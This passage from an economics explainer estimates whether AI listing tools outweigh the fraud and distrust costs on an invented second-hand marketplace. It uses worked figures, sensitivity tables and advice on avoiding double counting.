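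#### Second-hand marketplaces and small online shops

Small shops and people selling on second-hand marketplaces gain a lot from AI because it writes their descriptions and answers their customers, which large retailers could already pay people to do. They also lose the most trust, because the same tools make fake shops look just as good and buyers may have little else to go on. A small shop may have few reviews, and strangers on second-hand marketplaces often trade only once.

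The table's figures come from the invented marketplace, but a cost of around $1 per $100 is plausible. In the model of Amazon, fake reviews cost shoppers up to about 1% of the price of a typical product. That estimate covers a well-known site before generative AI, and it includes harm from false information as well as from distrust. It shows that deception can cost about this much on a marketplace that keeps working, but it doesn't show that AI has added this much.

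If worried shoppers mostly move to large retailers, which also save money with AI, combining the figures for all retailers would hide the damage to small ones.

#### Work inside firms

Much of the measured productivity gain comes from work inside firms, where people seldom have to trust strangers. A manager who asks a colleague for a summary knows who wrote it, will see that person again and can ask about anything that looks wrong. AI may make the summary worse, but the lower quality should already reduce the measured gain.

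At the average saving of 1.4% of working time, AI is worth $1.40 for every $100 of pay, if the saved time goes into useful work. If every employee spent two extra minutes of an eight-hour day checking that messages, receipts and callers are genuine, the checks would take 0.42% of the day and cost 42 cents per $100 of pay. They would have to take almost seven minutes a day to cancel the gain.

Most employees probably need to spend far less than two minutes on checks, because the risk is concentrated where a firm deals with outsiders or moves money. Staff who pay invoices, reset passwords or hire people may need to spend much more, but a firm can focus its checks on them. A second approver, for example, could have stopped the Hong Kong fraud without changing how anyone else worked. An online marketplace can't focus its checks in this way because it has to protect every sale.

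This makes it quite possible for AI to raise total output while small sellers, newcomers and people who bank by phone become worse off. The market does not automatically pass a firm's savings on to them.

### The marketplace's final account

In the invented marketplace, AI has so far appeared only as a source of fraud, but honest sellers use it too. Suppose they write 10 million listings a year, including some that never sell, and AI saves three minutes on each. At $24 an hour:

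10 million listings × 3 minutes × $24 an hour = $12 million

The table compares this saving with the costs under the old defences and under the new $3 million defence. Fraudsters also lose some sales when buyers stay away. If fraud is still 3% of the 9.5 million sales that remain, fraudsters take $28.5 million, which is $18.5 million more than without AI. With the new defence, fraud is 1.5% of 9.75 million sales, and fraudsters take $4.6 million more than without AI.

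| | Old defences | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from listing tools | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Indirect and defence costs | $13.1 million | $9.7 million |
| Balance | −$1.1 million | +$2.3 million |
| Rise in money stolen | $18.5 million | $4.6 million |
| All costs, including the rise in money stolen | $31.6 million | $14.3 million |
| Balance, including the rise in money stolen | −$19.6 million | −$2.3 million |

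(Keeping the earlier round figures of 300,000 and 150,000 frauds would give total costs of $33.1 million and $14.7 million.)

Distrust costs slightly more than AI saves with the old defences, but with the new one AI leaves the marketplace a little better off. If we count stolen money as a cost, AI does more harm than good in both cases, though most of that harm is a transfer to criminals. Readers who think criminals' gains should count for nothing will prefer the last row.

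A strict comparison of value created with value destroyed also includes the surplus lost when fraudulent sales replace honest ones. This loss was $4.0 million before the defence and $1.0 million after. Including it brings the balance to −$5.1 million before the defence and +$1.3 million after, so the marketplace still gains only with the defence in place.

#### Assumptions that reverse the answer

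The difference between the gains and the costs is small compared with either total, so modest changes in the assumptions can reverse which is larger. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, excluding stolen money and displaced surplus.

| Assumption | Balance with old defences | Balance with new defence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −$1.1 million | +$2.3 million |
| AI saves two minutes per listing | −$5.1 million | −$1.7 million |
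| AI saves four minutes per listing | +$2.9 million | +$6.3 million |
| Buyers' time is worth $12 an hour | +$2.7 million | +$4.3 million |
| Buyers' and sellers' time is worth $12 an hour | −$3.3 million | −$1.7 million |
| All missing buyers buy elsewhere | +$1.9 million | +$3.8 million |
| All missing buyers buy nothing | −$5.6 million | +$0.1 million |

A minute per listing is worth $4 million, more than the balance in either column. An analyst should therefore time sellers working with and without the tool, including the time they spend correcting its mistakes, before refining the estimates of fear.

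The result depends almost as much on the value of time, and an analyst can bias it by valuing buyers' and sellers' time differently. A lower value for buyers may be reasonable if they check sellers in the evening while professional sellers write listings during working hours. But on a second-hand marketplace, both are often using their free time, so their time should be valued equally. Halving the value of buyers' time alone makes AI look beneficial even with the old defences, but AI looks harmful even with the new defence if everyone's time is worth half as much.

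The table does not include two further assumptions. The listing tools might help buyers find things they would otherwise miss. Each new honest sale adds $20 of surplus, so 55,000 more, an increase of about 0.6%, would cover the $1.1 million shortfall. The new defence might also block honest sellers by mistake. If it blocked a little over 2% of honest sales, at a loss of $11 each, the $2.3 million gain would disappear.

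### Counting the same dollar twice

Gains and costs often affect the same prices, so they are easy to double count. If sellers pass on half of the $12 million gain through lower prices, buyers get $6 million and sellers keep the other $6 million. The total is still $12 million, and counting the lower prices as a separate benefit would raise it to $18 million. Similarly, the marketplace may recover the $3 million cost of its defence through higher fees, but those fees add no further cost unless they also prevent some sales.

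AI that detects fraud creates a similar problem. The cost estimate already includes its benefit, as fewer thefts, fewer buyers staying away and shorter checks. A bank that also lists "AI savings on fraud" among its productivity gains would count that benefit twice.

Estimates from different levels of the economy overlap too. The $165 billion covers all American output, including the work of freelancers, banks and online shops, so adding separate gains for those markets would count them twice. Losses calculated from growth coefficients also cover the whole economy, so adding losses from individual markets would count those twice as well.

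Missing buyers need the most care because they can appear in four estimates. Someone who loses money to a fake shop and stops buying may be counted as a person who avoids purchases out of fear, a victim who leaves a platform, a lost sale reported by an honest seller, and a customer whose absence drives other sellers away. The analyst can prevent this double counting by listing the purchases that did not happen and assigning each one a single cause. If a purchase has several causes, the analyst can divide it between them, as long as the shares add up to one.
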